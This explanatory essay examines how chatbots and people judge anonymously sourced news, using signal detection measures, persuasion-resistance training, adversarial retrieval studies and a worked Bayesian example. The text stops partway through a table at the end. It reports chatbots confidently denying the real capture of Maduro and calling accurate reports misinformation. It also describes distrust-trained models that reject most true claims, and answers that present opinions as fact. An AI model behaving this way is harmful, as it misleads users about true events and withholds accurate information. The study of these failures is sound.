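Access to fact-checks isn't always enough. In August 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims, and some gave misinformation even though the charity had already published articles on those images and claims. In September, Grok repeatedly said that an altered photograph of a White House dinner for Xi Jinping was authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot said it didn't have enough evidence.

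Video was even harder at the start of the year. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, found that three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's own ChatGPT, failed to recognise unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's Sora generator in 78% to 95% of prompts.

### Places are easier than dates

Models do better when they only have to recognise a place. *GeoRC* (2026) compared them with champion players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street scene is. Large models such as Gemini and GPT-5 came close to the champions at naming the location, but were worse at giving reasons that somebody else could check. A chatbot user who gets a place name without such reasons can't tell whether the inference is sound.

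Newer models aren't always better at working out where a photograph was taken. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that in the summer of 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of its staff's holiday photographs. Google's AI Mode did best, and GPT-5 did worse than the older model it had replaced.

Dates are much harder to infer than places. Tonglet and colleagues tested five small open models on New York Times photographs without reverse image search. The models named the exact place for 16% to 33% of the pictures, but the exact date for only 1% to 3%. Giving them the three most relevant articles from a news archive raised these figures to 33% to 36% for places and 3% to 5% for dates. Larger models would probably do better, but a street or a hotel ballroom looks much the same from one week to the next. For the photograph of the two chief executives,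 a reader would most need to know the date.

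## What is lost when a model is taught to distrust unnamed sources?

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught nearly every false image by rejecting most of the sound ones too, and the same could happen with unnamed sources. A developer could train a model to discount reports from "people familiar with the matter", find that it accepts fewer false reports, and never notice how many true ones it now rejects.

Psychologists who study misinformation call the ability to tell true claims from false ones discernment. Blanket cynicism lowers belief in all claims of a type, true or false, without improving discernment. A test made up entirely of false claims can't distinguish discernment from cynicism, and counting correct answers on a test that mixes true and false claims isn't enough either. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that someone who believes everything can get the same score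 as someone who believes nothing.

### Measuring discernment and bias

Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two. It needs two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the model accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that it accepts. From these come a measure of discernment, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and a measure of bias, the criterion c:

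d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1.

Suppose the model gives every claim a score for how true it seems. True claims score higher on average, but the scores overlap, and the model accepts every claim above some cut-off. d′ is the distance between the average scores of true and false claims, and c is the position of the cut-off. A negative c means the model accepts claims readily, and a positive c means it is strict. Moving the cut-off changes both H and F but does not change d′.

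Take an invented model that accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Its d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. After training in distrust it accepts 69% of true claims and 15% of false ones, and its d′ is 0.50 − (−1.04), which is again about 1.5. The model is no better at telling true from false, and only its cut-off has moved. The last row of the table adds a model that really has improved:

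| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Errors if nine in ten claims are true | Errors if one in three is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | −0.51 | 13% | 30% |
| After training in distrust | 69% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.27 | 29% | 20% |
| With better discernment | 90% | 24% | 2.0 | −0.29 | 11% | 19% |

If 900 of 1,000 claims are true, the original model wrongly rejects 90 true ones and wrongly accepts 40 false ones, a total of 130 errors. The distrustful model accepts only 15 false claims but rejects 279 true ones, a total of 294. A developer who tested only on false claims would see the error rate fall from 40% to 15% and might release the distrustful model.

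Distrust reduces errors when most claims are false. In Ahern and Sosyura's study, roughly one in three merger rumours led to a public bid within a year, and at that rate the stricter model makes a third fewer errors. The two models make the same number of errors when about 54% of claims are true. Whether distrust helps therefore depends on a base rate that nobody has measured for most kinds of anonymously sourced news. Better discernment reduces errors at both base rates in the table.

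### What happened when people were warned about misinformation

The best evidence that warnings can produce cynicism comes from experiments on people. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 adults in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation, depending on the participant's group. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

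In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false claims, and four of the six also lowered belief in the true ones. Fact-checks that named whoever made the false claim reduced ratings of false claims by an estimated 0.35 on the study's scale and ratings of true claims by 0.11. Tips on spotting biased news lowered belief in true claims but not in false ones. In Poland, four of the six versions lowered belief in true claims, and only the fact-checks lowered belief in false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

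Hoes and colleagues also measured discernment by subtracting the ratings of false claims from those of true ones. Only the fact-checks improved discernment, and only in the United States. News coverage that stressed misinformation without mentioning its rarity worsened discernment in Poland.

The American effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again a week later. That is reassuring about people, but a model keeps what it learned until somebody retrains it. Real campaigns may also work differently, because the researchers invented the false claims and more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what distinguished their version. Hoes (2026) has since raised the idea of teaching people to recognise trustworthy content instead of harmful content.

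### The dispute over misinformation games

Some psychologists try to "inoculate" people against misinformation with games in which they practise its tricks. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player builds a following by impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. The original studies reported that players became better at spotting misinformation.

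Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of those studies in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. Participants had rated news on seven-point scales, so the researchers could plot a curve of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every point on the scale. The area under the curve measures discernment, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection, without assuming bell-shaped distributions as d′ does.

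They then compared eight experiments in which people played one of the games with five in which people played *Tetris* or no game. The games made players 0.41 standard deviations more inclined than the control groups to call any news false. The gain in discernment was 0.08 standard deviations and not statistically significant. But the published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.22 to 0.38, so the games may have improved discernment a little. The study is much stronger evidence that players became more suspicious than that their discernment didn't improve.

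A later paper, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), came to the opposite conclusion. Across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. The cognitive scientist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, found this fairly persuasive but noted that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, running 33 of them doesn't remove it. This is a milder form of the problem of counting reposts, because each experiment collected new data.

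Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players improved more when they practised on examples and learned whether they had been right. Feedback on true and false items shows people which clues are reliable, which a general warning to be careful does not. A model trained on real reports with known outcomes would get this kind of feedback.

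### Are people too gullible to begin with?

Discounting unnamed sources in general makes more sense for a reader who believes too much. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged true and false news. People were good at telling the two apart, by 1.12 standard deviations on average. When they erred, they were somewhat more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there may be more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news.

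Most of these experiments took their false headlines from fact-checking sites, which tend to pick striking falsehoods. Three of the papers instead collected headlines from news outlets in real time and had them checked shortly after publication. In those three, people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and leaned towards believing too much. A chatbot faced with this morning's takeover story is in the second situation, because no fact-checker has yet picked out the obvious fakes. The average scepticism in the meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence of how people, let alone models, treat fresh reports from unnamed sources.

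People were also much more sceptical of news that favoured their political opponents, though no worse at telling whether it was true. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this as a third factor, separate from discernment and general suspicion. This matters for models too, because a model could discount unnamed sources less when they appear in outlets whose names it favours.

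### Training models to resist

Researchers have found the same trade-off in language models, and in some cases a way to avoid it. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had pairs of small models argue about trivia questions and used the arguments as training examples. One version of each model learned only to resist being talked out of a correct answer, another learned only to accept corrections, and a third learned from an equal mix of both.

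Half the test examples started with a correct answer, and another speaker then argued for a wrong one. The other half started with a wrong answer, and the other speaker offered the correct one.

| Model and training | Correct when pushed towards a wrong answer | Correct when offered the right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B, resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
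| Mistral-7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Mistral's results are close to a pure shift in bias. Training it to resist raised its score against wrong answers by 39 percentage points and cut its score on right ones by 43, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. The larger Llama model got worse overall, although its results varied a lot between training runs. Balanced training improved the Llama model on both halves of the test. If accepted corrections count as hits and lost correct answers as false alarms, its d′ rose from about 0.4 to 1.3. This conversion is rough, because a model can also lose a correct answer by switching to one nobody suggested.

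On a separate set of questions in which an adversary argued only for falsehoods, the untrained Llama adopted the false answer 61% of the time, the balanced version 23% and the resist-only version 15%. A developer who had run only that test would have wrongly chosen the resist-only version, which rejected most corrections.

These were 2024 models answering trivia questions in conversation, not weighing news, and today's models are far stronger. The reason the balanced training worked is more relevant. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined when a smaller Llama changed its mind, and could predict this with 96% accuracy, almost entirely from how probable the model had found the two answers. The model compared the new answer with what it already knew. That works for a question about who scored in the 1966 World Cup final, but much less well for secret takeover talks, about which the model knows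 nothing, and it could lead the model to reject a true report of something surprising that has just happened.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested three models on health questions and found that they answered most accurately when given helpful documents and least accurately when given deliberately misleading ones. Without any documents, the models answered between 63% and 82% of neutrally worded questions correctly. A model that ignored its search results would stay at that level, protected from misleading documents but unable to benefit from helpful ones.

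Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, tried to teach models when to rely on retrieved text and when to rely on memory. Their training examples include cases where only the retrieved text supports the right answer, cases where only the model's memory does, and cases where both do. The last kind is meant to keep the model from learning to distrust everything. They report that the method made models more resistant to misleading documents while preserving their use of correct ones. But it requires a known right answer to every training question, and it leaves out questions that neither source can answer. For an anonymously sourced report, the right answer may not emerge for months, if at all, so developers would have to train on old reports whose outcomes are known.

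Another experiment suggests giving the model better evidence instead of adjusting its suspicion. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could correct a mistake when their memory had kept only a lossy record. When given the correct value, Anthropic's Opus adopted it in 22% of trials and otherwise declined to answer. It adopted a confidently stated wrong value in 3% of trials. When the researchers restored the original source material, the leading models rejected the wrong value every time and worked out the right one. Opus had refused most corrections, true or false, because it had nothing to check them against. A chatbot that receives the $40 price in an unattributed chunk is in much the same position.

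### The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, American forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. By 8:35 that morning, Eastern time, Fortune had a report online by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* says that the magazine WIRED asked four AI products about the attack a little before nine: the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search service Perplexity.

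ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and offered reasons why the user might be confused, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" (quoted by Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*). Perplexity also denied the event and suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the chatbots gave these answers because they failed to search the web. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had no information about events after September 2024. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched and answered correctly. There is no sign that either chatbot read the reports and rejected them, so too much training in scepticism is unlikely to be the cause. Anonymity was not a factor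 either, since the United States had announced the capture openly.

A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on it. If that is right, the system's suspicion kept it from finding the evidence that would have removed the suspicion. A model that had learned to treat claims from unnamed sources as probably false could do the same with the takeover story, by deciding early that it was a rumour and never looking for a second report.

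Perplexity's wording made the mistake worse. CJR objects that an answer like this tells people they have been misled when they are right. An answer of "I found no reports of this" would have been just as wrong about Venezuela, but less likely to persuade the user to stop looking.

These studies and cases deal with posts about misinformation, arguments over trivia, planted documents and a missed search, not with anonymous sourcing itself. They show that people and models can become more suspicious without getting better at telling true claims from false ones, and that tests with only false claims don't reveal this problem. Any estimate of how large the effect would be for unnamed sources in news would be a guess.

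### The case for a heavy default discount

Even so, there is a serious argument for making a model mark down unnamed sources heavily unless it finds a good reason not to.

People leak for a purpose. The adviser who leaks a $40 offer to attract a rival bidder chooses which facts the newspaper gets, and may leave out that the talks are close to collapse. The resulting article could be accurate in every word and still mislead readers. An editor who knows the adviser's name can allow for this, but a chatbot can't, and the article may not mention the motive.

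One kind of error can also do much more harm than the other. If a chatbot wrongly doubts a takeover report, the user can read the newspaper or wait for an announcement. If it wrongly tells a thousand people that a named executive took bribes, the executive may lose their job and can't confront the unnamed accuser. The newspaper may later print a correction, but the people who got the chatbot's answer will probably never see it.

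Attackers also adapt to whatever a model rewards. According to *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), existing defences mainly counter fabricated evidence and attacks on particular claims, while attackers are moving to methods that work across many topics and questions. If models learned to trust "a person who read the board meeting minutes" more than "a source", fake news sites could quickly adopt the longer phrase. Attackers can't game a flat discount this way, because it applies equally to all unnamed sources, however they are described.

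A flat rule is also simple, so outsiders can check whether a model follows it. This is much harder with a judgement that combines a dozen clues.

### Does the argument hold?

The point about harm is the strongest, but it applies only to some claims. In the invented model from earlier, with nine in ten claims true, training in distrust prevented 25 false acceptances per 1,000 claims and caused 189 extra rejections of true ones. That trade is worthwhile only if accepting a false claim does at least 7.6 times as much harm as rejecting a true one, which seems plausible for an accusation of bribery against a private person but not for a report that two companies are talking. With one claim in three true, the stricter model is better even when both errors are equally harmful. The argument therefore supports heavily discounting damaging claims about individuals and kinds of report that usually turn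 out false, but not everything an unnamed person says.

A flat discount on unnamed sources protects against attackers less than it seems to, because although they can't avoid it by describing a source better, they can still make up a name. The operator of a fake site can easily attribute a story to "Sarah Kim, a senior analyst," while a real newspaper that has promised its source confidentiality has to leave the name out. The discount would then fall mostly on publishers that keep their promises. A fabricator can't easily produce a publisher with a record and a reputation to lose, so distrusting anonymous publishers would do more good than distrusting anonymous sources.

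Leaks serve their sources, and so do statements on the record. If company A denies the talks through a named spokesperson, the denial is at least as self-interested as the leak. A person or company accused of something can nearly always find somebody willing to deny it by name, while the accusers may have good reason to stay anonymous. A model that discounts unnamed sources and takes named ones at face value will therefore tend to side with the accused. In the Lewinsky scandal, a named lawyer's public denials helped persuade people that an accurate report about a dress was false.

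A model can also count the same doubt twice when it discounts a report because the source is unnamed. Suppose 90% of a newspaper's anonymously sourced reports on mergers have proved true. That figure already reflects its sources' motives and its editors' mistakes. If a model starts from those 9-to-1 odds and halves them because the source is unnamed, it ends up at 82% for no good reason. The discount is justified only if the starting figure came from a broader group, such as all the newspaper's merger reports, and the anonymously sourced reports did worse than the rest of that group.

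### Wrongdoing that nobody will describe on the record

A default discount is hardest to justify when the people who know the truth can't safely give their names. Suppose three employees tell the newspaper that company B has been hiding losses from A during the talks. B would fire all three if it found out who they were. No document has surfaced, and B's spokesperson denies everything.

A model with a heavy default discount would treat the lack of a named witness as a reason for doubt. The strength of that reason depends on how likely a named witness would be if the claim were true. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a named witness would come forward in 10% of cases where a company really was hiding losses, and in 2% of cases where it wasn't. The absence of a named witness then has a likelihood ratio of 90/98, or 0.92, which would lower the probability that the company was hiding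 losses from 50% to 48%.

The lack of a named witness is nearly worthless as evidence in the previous story, but it is close to decisive against a report of a large fire in a city centre. If the fire were real, somebody would almost certainly have described it under their own name. If that would happen in 98% of real cases and 2% of false ones, the absence of a named witness has a likelihood ratio of 2/98, or about 0.02, which lowers a probability of 50% to 2%.

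A model that discounts all unnamed sources by the same amount errs most where retaliation is most likely, because a missing name is the weakest evidence there that a source is unreliable. A company that scared its staff into speaking only anonymously would also make chatbots doubt what they said. In both the Watergate and Abu Ghraib scandals, powerful institutions could punish the people who talked.

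A model still shouldn't believe every anonymous accuser. Fear of retaliation can explain why a true claim lacks a named source, but a liar can use the same excuse. The missing name therefore doesn't support the claim, and the model has to judge the claim on other evidence, such as which newspaper published it, how the employees knew about the losses, and whether anyone else has seen the accounts. If the only evidence is an anonymous publisher quoting anonymous employees about a named executive, the low base rate and the risk of harm are both reasons to discount the claim heavily. A chatbot can also report that the newspaper has made the claim without accepting or rejecting it, an option that the models in these experiments mostly lacked.

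A developer who wants to try a default discount can at least measure what is lost. The true reports in the test set should include some about wrongdoing that institutions denied at the time. The developer should publish H and F separately for accusations, business news and political leaks, because a combined average could hide the fact that a model handles takeover rumours well but rejects nearly every whistleblower.

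## How much weight should an anonymously sourced claim get, and how should the answer word it?

A developer who decides against discounting all unnamed sources by the same amount still has to choose what a chatbot should do with the takeover story. The chatbot could trust the newspaper, judge the claim by the evidence for it, repeat the claim with its attribution and let the reader decide, or leave it out until somebody confirms it. Each policy suits some questions better than others.

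### When to trust, judge, attribute or omit

Trusting the outlet makes sense because somebody at the newspaper knows who the two people are and could ask them how they learned the price. This policy works best when it relies on how often the outlet and the reporter have been right about similar stories, not on the outlet's fame. Dana Priest, an investigative reporter at The Washington Post, told MPR News in 2017 that readers should look up the reporter, because journalists who are always inaccurate eventually lose their jobs. The policy is fast and good enough for routine claims that do little harm if wrong, such as a report that a new phone will come in green, but it works badly for claims that no later event will test.

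Judging each claim takes more work. The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports*, a guide for teachers, suggests asking why the source wants anonymity and why they decided to talk. It also suggests checking how often the reporter relies on unnamed sources, whether they cover the subject regularly and whether they also write opinion pieces. Judging each claim suits a user with a decision to make, such as someone who owns shares in B and wonders whether to sell. They need to know how likely an offer is, and attributing the claim to the newspaper doesn't tell them that.

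Clues about an anonymous source can be hard to interpret. The News Literacy Project gives "a committee aide who was not authorized to speak publicly about the meeting" as an explanation that readers can evaluate, but the standards editor of The New York Times thought "not authorized" was close to useless. "Committee aide" is probably the helpful part, because it places the source near the meeting.

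Repeating the claim with its attribution suits cases where the user asks what people are reporting, or where the evidence in a dispute doesn't clearly favour anyone. FiveThirtyEight's *When to trust a story that uses unnamed sources* (2017) describes one such dispute, the investigations into Donald Trump's alleged ties to Russia, in which all sides leaked information that favoured them. A chatbot that attributes each leak at least avoids adopting one side's version. But readers can't judge the claim well if the answer leaves out which outlet published it, how the source knew or who denies it. Attribution also does little to protect a person accused of a crime, because their name still appears next to the accusation.

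Leaving the claim out is right when the question is about settled facts. If somebody asks who owns B, the answer is its present shareholders, even if secret talks are under way. It is also right when the claim accuses a private person and appears only on a site with no identifiable owner. But leaving out every anonymously sourced claim would hide a great deal. Barton Gellman of the Century Foundation, an American think tank, told MPR News that people would "know almost nothing" useful for debating foreign policy or national security if they relied on official statements alone. Omission can also mislead. If a user asks whether A is buying B and the answer says only that neither company has announced a deal, the user may conclude that there are no talks.

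A chatbot can judge how likely an anonymously sourced claim is to be true, partly from the outlet's record. It can then attribute the claim in its answer by default, and leave it out only if it is irrelevant to the question or if the evidence for it is too weak to justify the harm it could do.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have long had to weigh reports from people they can't name. During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed a grading system, now known as the Admiralty system, which NATO later adopted. An officer gives the source a letter and the information a number. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the grades:

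| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

Under NATO's rules, officers should consider the two grades independently, because good sources sometimes pass on unlikely claims and unknown sources sometimes pass on facts that anyone can check. A respected newspaper's report might get a B5 if it contradicts all the other evidence. A report by the Kalamazoo Beacon, the one-candidate site with no known owner, could get an F1 if it describes a vote that the chatbot can look up in the congressional record.

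An F means that the officer has no basis for judging the source, perhaps because the source is new. It is not a worse grade than E, which goes to a source with a history of false information. A chatbot would have to give the two people in the takeover story an F, since it knows nothing about their past accuracy, but the newspaper that vouches for them might earn a B. A useful grading of the story therefore needs two letters, one for the people who talked and one for the newspaper.

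The numbers fit news less well. Under the definitions that Icard quotes, a claim gets a 4 if it is possible but there is no other information on it. Every exclusive story would therefore start as a 4, labelled "doubtfully true", however good its sources were. A developer who borrowed the system would do better to start from how often similar reports have proved true.

Officers also find it hard to judge the two grades separately. In a 1968 study of 695 ratings from American army exercises, 87% had the same position on both scales, such as B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 75%, and the officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on intelligence analysis, cites the explanation that B2 makes a report look valuable without making the officer look overconfident.

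A language model could easily develop the same habit, especially because an outlet's name strongly affects how models judge an article. A possible safeguard, suggested here without supporting results, is to have the model grade the information first, with the outlet's name removed, and then grade the outlet separately.

*From Unreliable Sources* raises the more basic objection that the system never combines the two grades. In terms of Bayes' rule, the number resembles the claim's probability before the report arrived and the letter resembles the report's likelihood ratio, and an analyst needs both. The essay attributes some intelligence failures to analysts who trusted a source and forgot how implausible the claim was, as with Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories. Israeli analysts made the opposite mistake in 1973, when they ignored sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

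### Accurate details and inside knowledge

Intelligence officers usually know who their source is, but police often don't. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court considered how much weight to give a tip from an unknown caller.

In October 1995 a caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a particular bus stop with a gun. The police knew nothing about the caller. Two officers went to the stop and found three young men, including 15-year-old J.L., who was wearing a plaid shirt. They saw no gun and no suspicious behaviour, but they searched J.L. and found a gun in his pocket.

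The Court unanimously held that the tip had to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", rejecting Florida's argument that the accurate description made it reliable. Anyone looking at the bus stop could have described J.L.'s shirt, so the description helped the police find the person the caller meant but didn't show that the caller knew about a hidden gun.

The same reasoning applies to an article about secret takeover talks. The article may correctly give the names of both chief executives, the address of one company's headquarters and the other's revenue last year, but the writer may have looked these up. A fabricator would get them right about as often as a reporter with real sources, so their likelihood ratio for the claim about the talks is close to 1. A model that gave an article more weight for any accurate detail would be easy to fool with public facts.

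The Court also noted that the caller had made no predictions, so the police could not test the caller's knowledge. News reports sometimes do include predictions. If the newspaper writes on Monday that A will cancel its investor meeting on Thursday, and A does so, its sources probably have some access to A's plans. But nobody outside the talks can check the $40 price before an offer. Newspaper reports of merger rumours did tend to be more accurate when they stated a price, but an anonymous publisher can make one up in seconds. The price should therefore count for much more when an outlet with something to lose has published it.

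Finding the gun didn't make the search lawful, because the Court judged the tip by what the officers knew before they searched. Likewise, a model's answer that relies on a baseless rumour is poorly justified even if the rumour turns out to be true.

The comparison is limited because the Court was deciding when police may search somebody, not how probable the caller's claim was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Bars Police Search Tied to Anonymous Tip*, the search would probably have been legal if the caller had given a name and other details that the police could check. Nobody had vouched for the caller, whereas an editor knows the newspaper's sources, so the case is a better guide to anonymous publishers than to anonymous sources.

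The US Supreme Court left open whether a great enough danger, such as a reported bomb, could justify a search on a weaker tip. A chatbot should also separate how likely a claim is to be true from how much evidence the chatbot needs before mentioning it. Suppose two reports each have a 10% chance of being true. One cites unnamed health officials and warns that a brand of baby milk is contaminated, and the other accuses a named teacher of theft. If a parent asks whether the milk is safe, the chatbot should mention the contamination report, its source and its uncertainty. It has no good reason to repeat the accusation against the teacher.

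### Working out a probability

The parts of a weighing procedure are now in place. For any claim from an unnamed source, a model or the system around it can take these steps:

1. Find out who vouches for the source. If nobody identifiable does, treat the page as a lead and look for better evidence.
2. Find the originating report, and count its copies as part of it.
3. State the exact claim, and start from the base rate for published reports of that kind.
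4. Adjust for clues that the base rate doesn't already include: how close the source was to the events, the source's motive, inside details, the number of independent sources, and any denial or confirmation.
5. Choose the wording according to the probability, the question and the harm that a mistake could do.

In the takeover example, the newspaper vouches for the two people, and the other eleven articles are reposts. The user asks whether A is buying B, but the best data are on whether a target company receives a public bid from anyone. In Ahern and Sosyura's sample of merger rumours, 33% of targets received one within a year, which is odds of 1 to 2.

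That 33% already includes the effect of publication, so the model must not raise the odds again because a newspaper ran the story. It can adjust the odds only for ways this story differs from the average one in the sample.

The odds of coming true were 3.7 times as high for reports of companies in talks as for speculative reports. The multiplier to apply to the 33% average is smaller, about 2.2, because that average already includes many reports of talks. This estimate is worked back from the mix of reports in the sample and assumes that the unclassified ones came true at the average rate. A stated price multiplied the odds by 1.9, but the average also includes some reports with a price, so the calculation below uses 1.5, an invented figure.

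| Evidence | Multiplier | Where the multiplier comes from | Probability of a bid within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper published a takeover report | None | Already in the base rate | 33% |
| The companies are in talks | 2.2 | Rough calculation from the merger study | 52% |
| The report gives a price | 1.5 | Invented, guided by the merger study | 62% |
| Two people are "familiar with the matter" | 1 | No data, so no change | 62% |
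| Eleven sites repeat the story | 1 | Copies add no evidence | 62% |

If the model had counted publication as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, it would have reached 83% instead of 62%.

If B declines to comment, the probability can stay at 62%, because the study used declining to comment as its baseline. If B confirms the talks, the study's multiplier of 3.4 raises it to 85%, though few companies in the sample confirmed anything. If B flatly denies the talks, an invented multiplier of 0.5 lowers it to 45%. The right multiplier depends on how often companies deny talks that are really taking place, and a carefully worded denial ("we have received no offer") may rule out very little.

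The two sources get a multiplier of 1 because "familiar with the matter" shows little about how they got their information. *From Unreliable Sources* suggests tracing the path from the event to the report and multiplying together the shares of information that survive each step. If an account that is 50% reliable reaches somebody who passes it on with 90% reliability, the result is 45% reliable. A banker who sat in the negotiations has a shorter path than a friend of that banker. If the newspaper had cited "a person who read the draft contract", a multiplier above 1 would be reasonable, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

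Agreement between sources can be strong evidence when the detail is hard to guess. In the essay's example, two people each blurt out a seven-digit number that they claim not to remember. If the numbers match, the odds against a coincidence are ten million to one, however unreliable each person is. The analyst still has to rule out a common origin, such as a taxi company's telephone number that both people have seen. Two newspapers that both report a price of $40 provide weaker evidence than two that both report $41.35, because a round number is much easier to guess. Both prices are equally easy to copy, though.

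The source's motive affects some claims more than others. An adviser who leaks A's talks to buy B in order to attract a rival bidder may succeed. The leak would then be good evidence that someone will bid for B, but weaker evidence that A will buy it.

So the 62% still isn't an answer to the user's question. If A makes three-quarters of the bids that follow reports like this one (another invented figure), the probability that A bids within a year is about 47%, and the probability that A completes the purchase is lower. The chance that talks are taking place is probably higher than 47%, because talks can fail before anyone makes an offer.

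All these results depend heavily on the starting probability. Some studies of takeover rumours found that only 10% to 30% led to a takeover. With the same multipliers, starting at 20% gives a 45% chance of a bid by anyone, and starting at 10% gives 27%. The merger study probably missed some confident, well-sourced stories, so the right starting probability for this story could also be above 33%. A chatbot that told a user "62%" would overstate the precision of the data. The calculation supports about as much as "somewhat more likely than not", and even that would be too exact for most kinds of news, because nobody has measured a base rate for them.

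### Can models find the clues?

The calculation depends on how well the model picks clues out of the article. In the test by Vincent and colleagues, even the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, found both the statement and the explanation of why its source belonged in the story in fewer than three cases in ten. That explanation usually shows how close the source was to the events. Results improved when a person's job title counted as part of the explanation, but even then no model recovered the explanation for more than about half of the statements it had found.

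Some of the mistakes would distort the weight of a claim. With early versions of the instructions, the models credited claims in leaked internal documents to the person named in the document, not to the unnamed person who had passed it to the reporter. If somebody leaked an email in which B's finance director mentioned the talks, a model that made this mistake would treat the director as a named source who had spoken openly. The models also sometimes summarised the explanation instead of copying it, which could easily turn "familiar with the talks" into "involved in the talks". Their results varied slightly when they reread the same article, so the researchers ran each test up to five times and averaged the scores.

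Vincent and colleagues didn't publish a separate score for anonymous sources, and they wrote that future tests would need more such sources. *Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles* (Spangher, Youn and colleagues, 2024) came closer, using labels that include named and unnamed individuals and groups. Two people labelling the same sources agreed well (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the distinction is fairly clear to humans. A small model trained on their labels scored 67 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers chose a small model so they could process millions of articles, and they expected a stronger one to do better.

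The newer *FactAppeal* collection also marks a source's title, office and other credentials, so researchers could use it to test whether models recognize signs of expertise or access. No direct successor to Vincent and colleagues' test seems to have used current models, which are probably much better at this. Making the model quote the exact words that justify each adjustment is a sensible precaution. If it finds no words showing that the source attended the negotiations, for example, the multiplier for closeness stays at 1.

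### Wording the answer

A model can weigh a claim well and still misstate it in the answer. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about up to 300 documents on American efforts to ban TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support. When the models made errors, they tended to add their own interpretation or to show "attribution drift", the researchers' term for presenting somebody's opinion as fact. They rarely invented names or numbers.

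In one case, a model restated a senator's opinion at a hearing as fact about TikTok's dangers. In another, a model presented the worries of a person quoted in a news article as its own. Some answers hedged with phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents, had unsupported statements in 13% of its answers, compared with 40% for each of the others, but it made the same kinds of mistake.

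The test covered one subject, a single researcher labelled all the answers, and the companies have since released newer models. Hagar and colleagues also didn't count how many of the errors were attribution drift. Their study is good evidence that "according to" can disappear between the document and the answer, but it isn't good evidence of how often that happens today.

The takeover story can go wrong in several ways:

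| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
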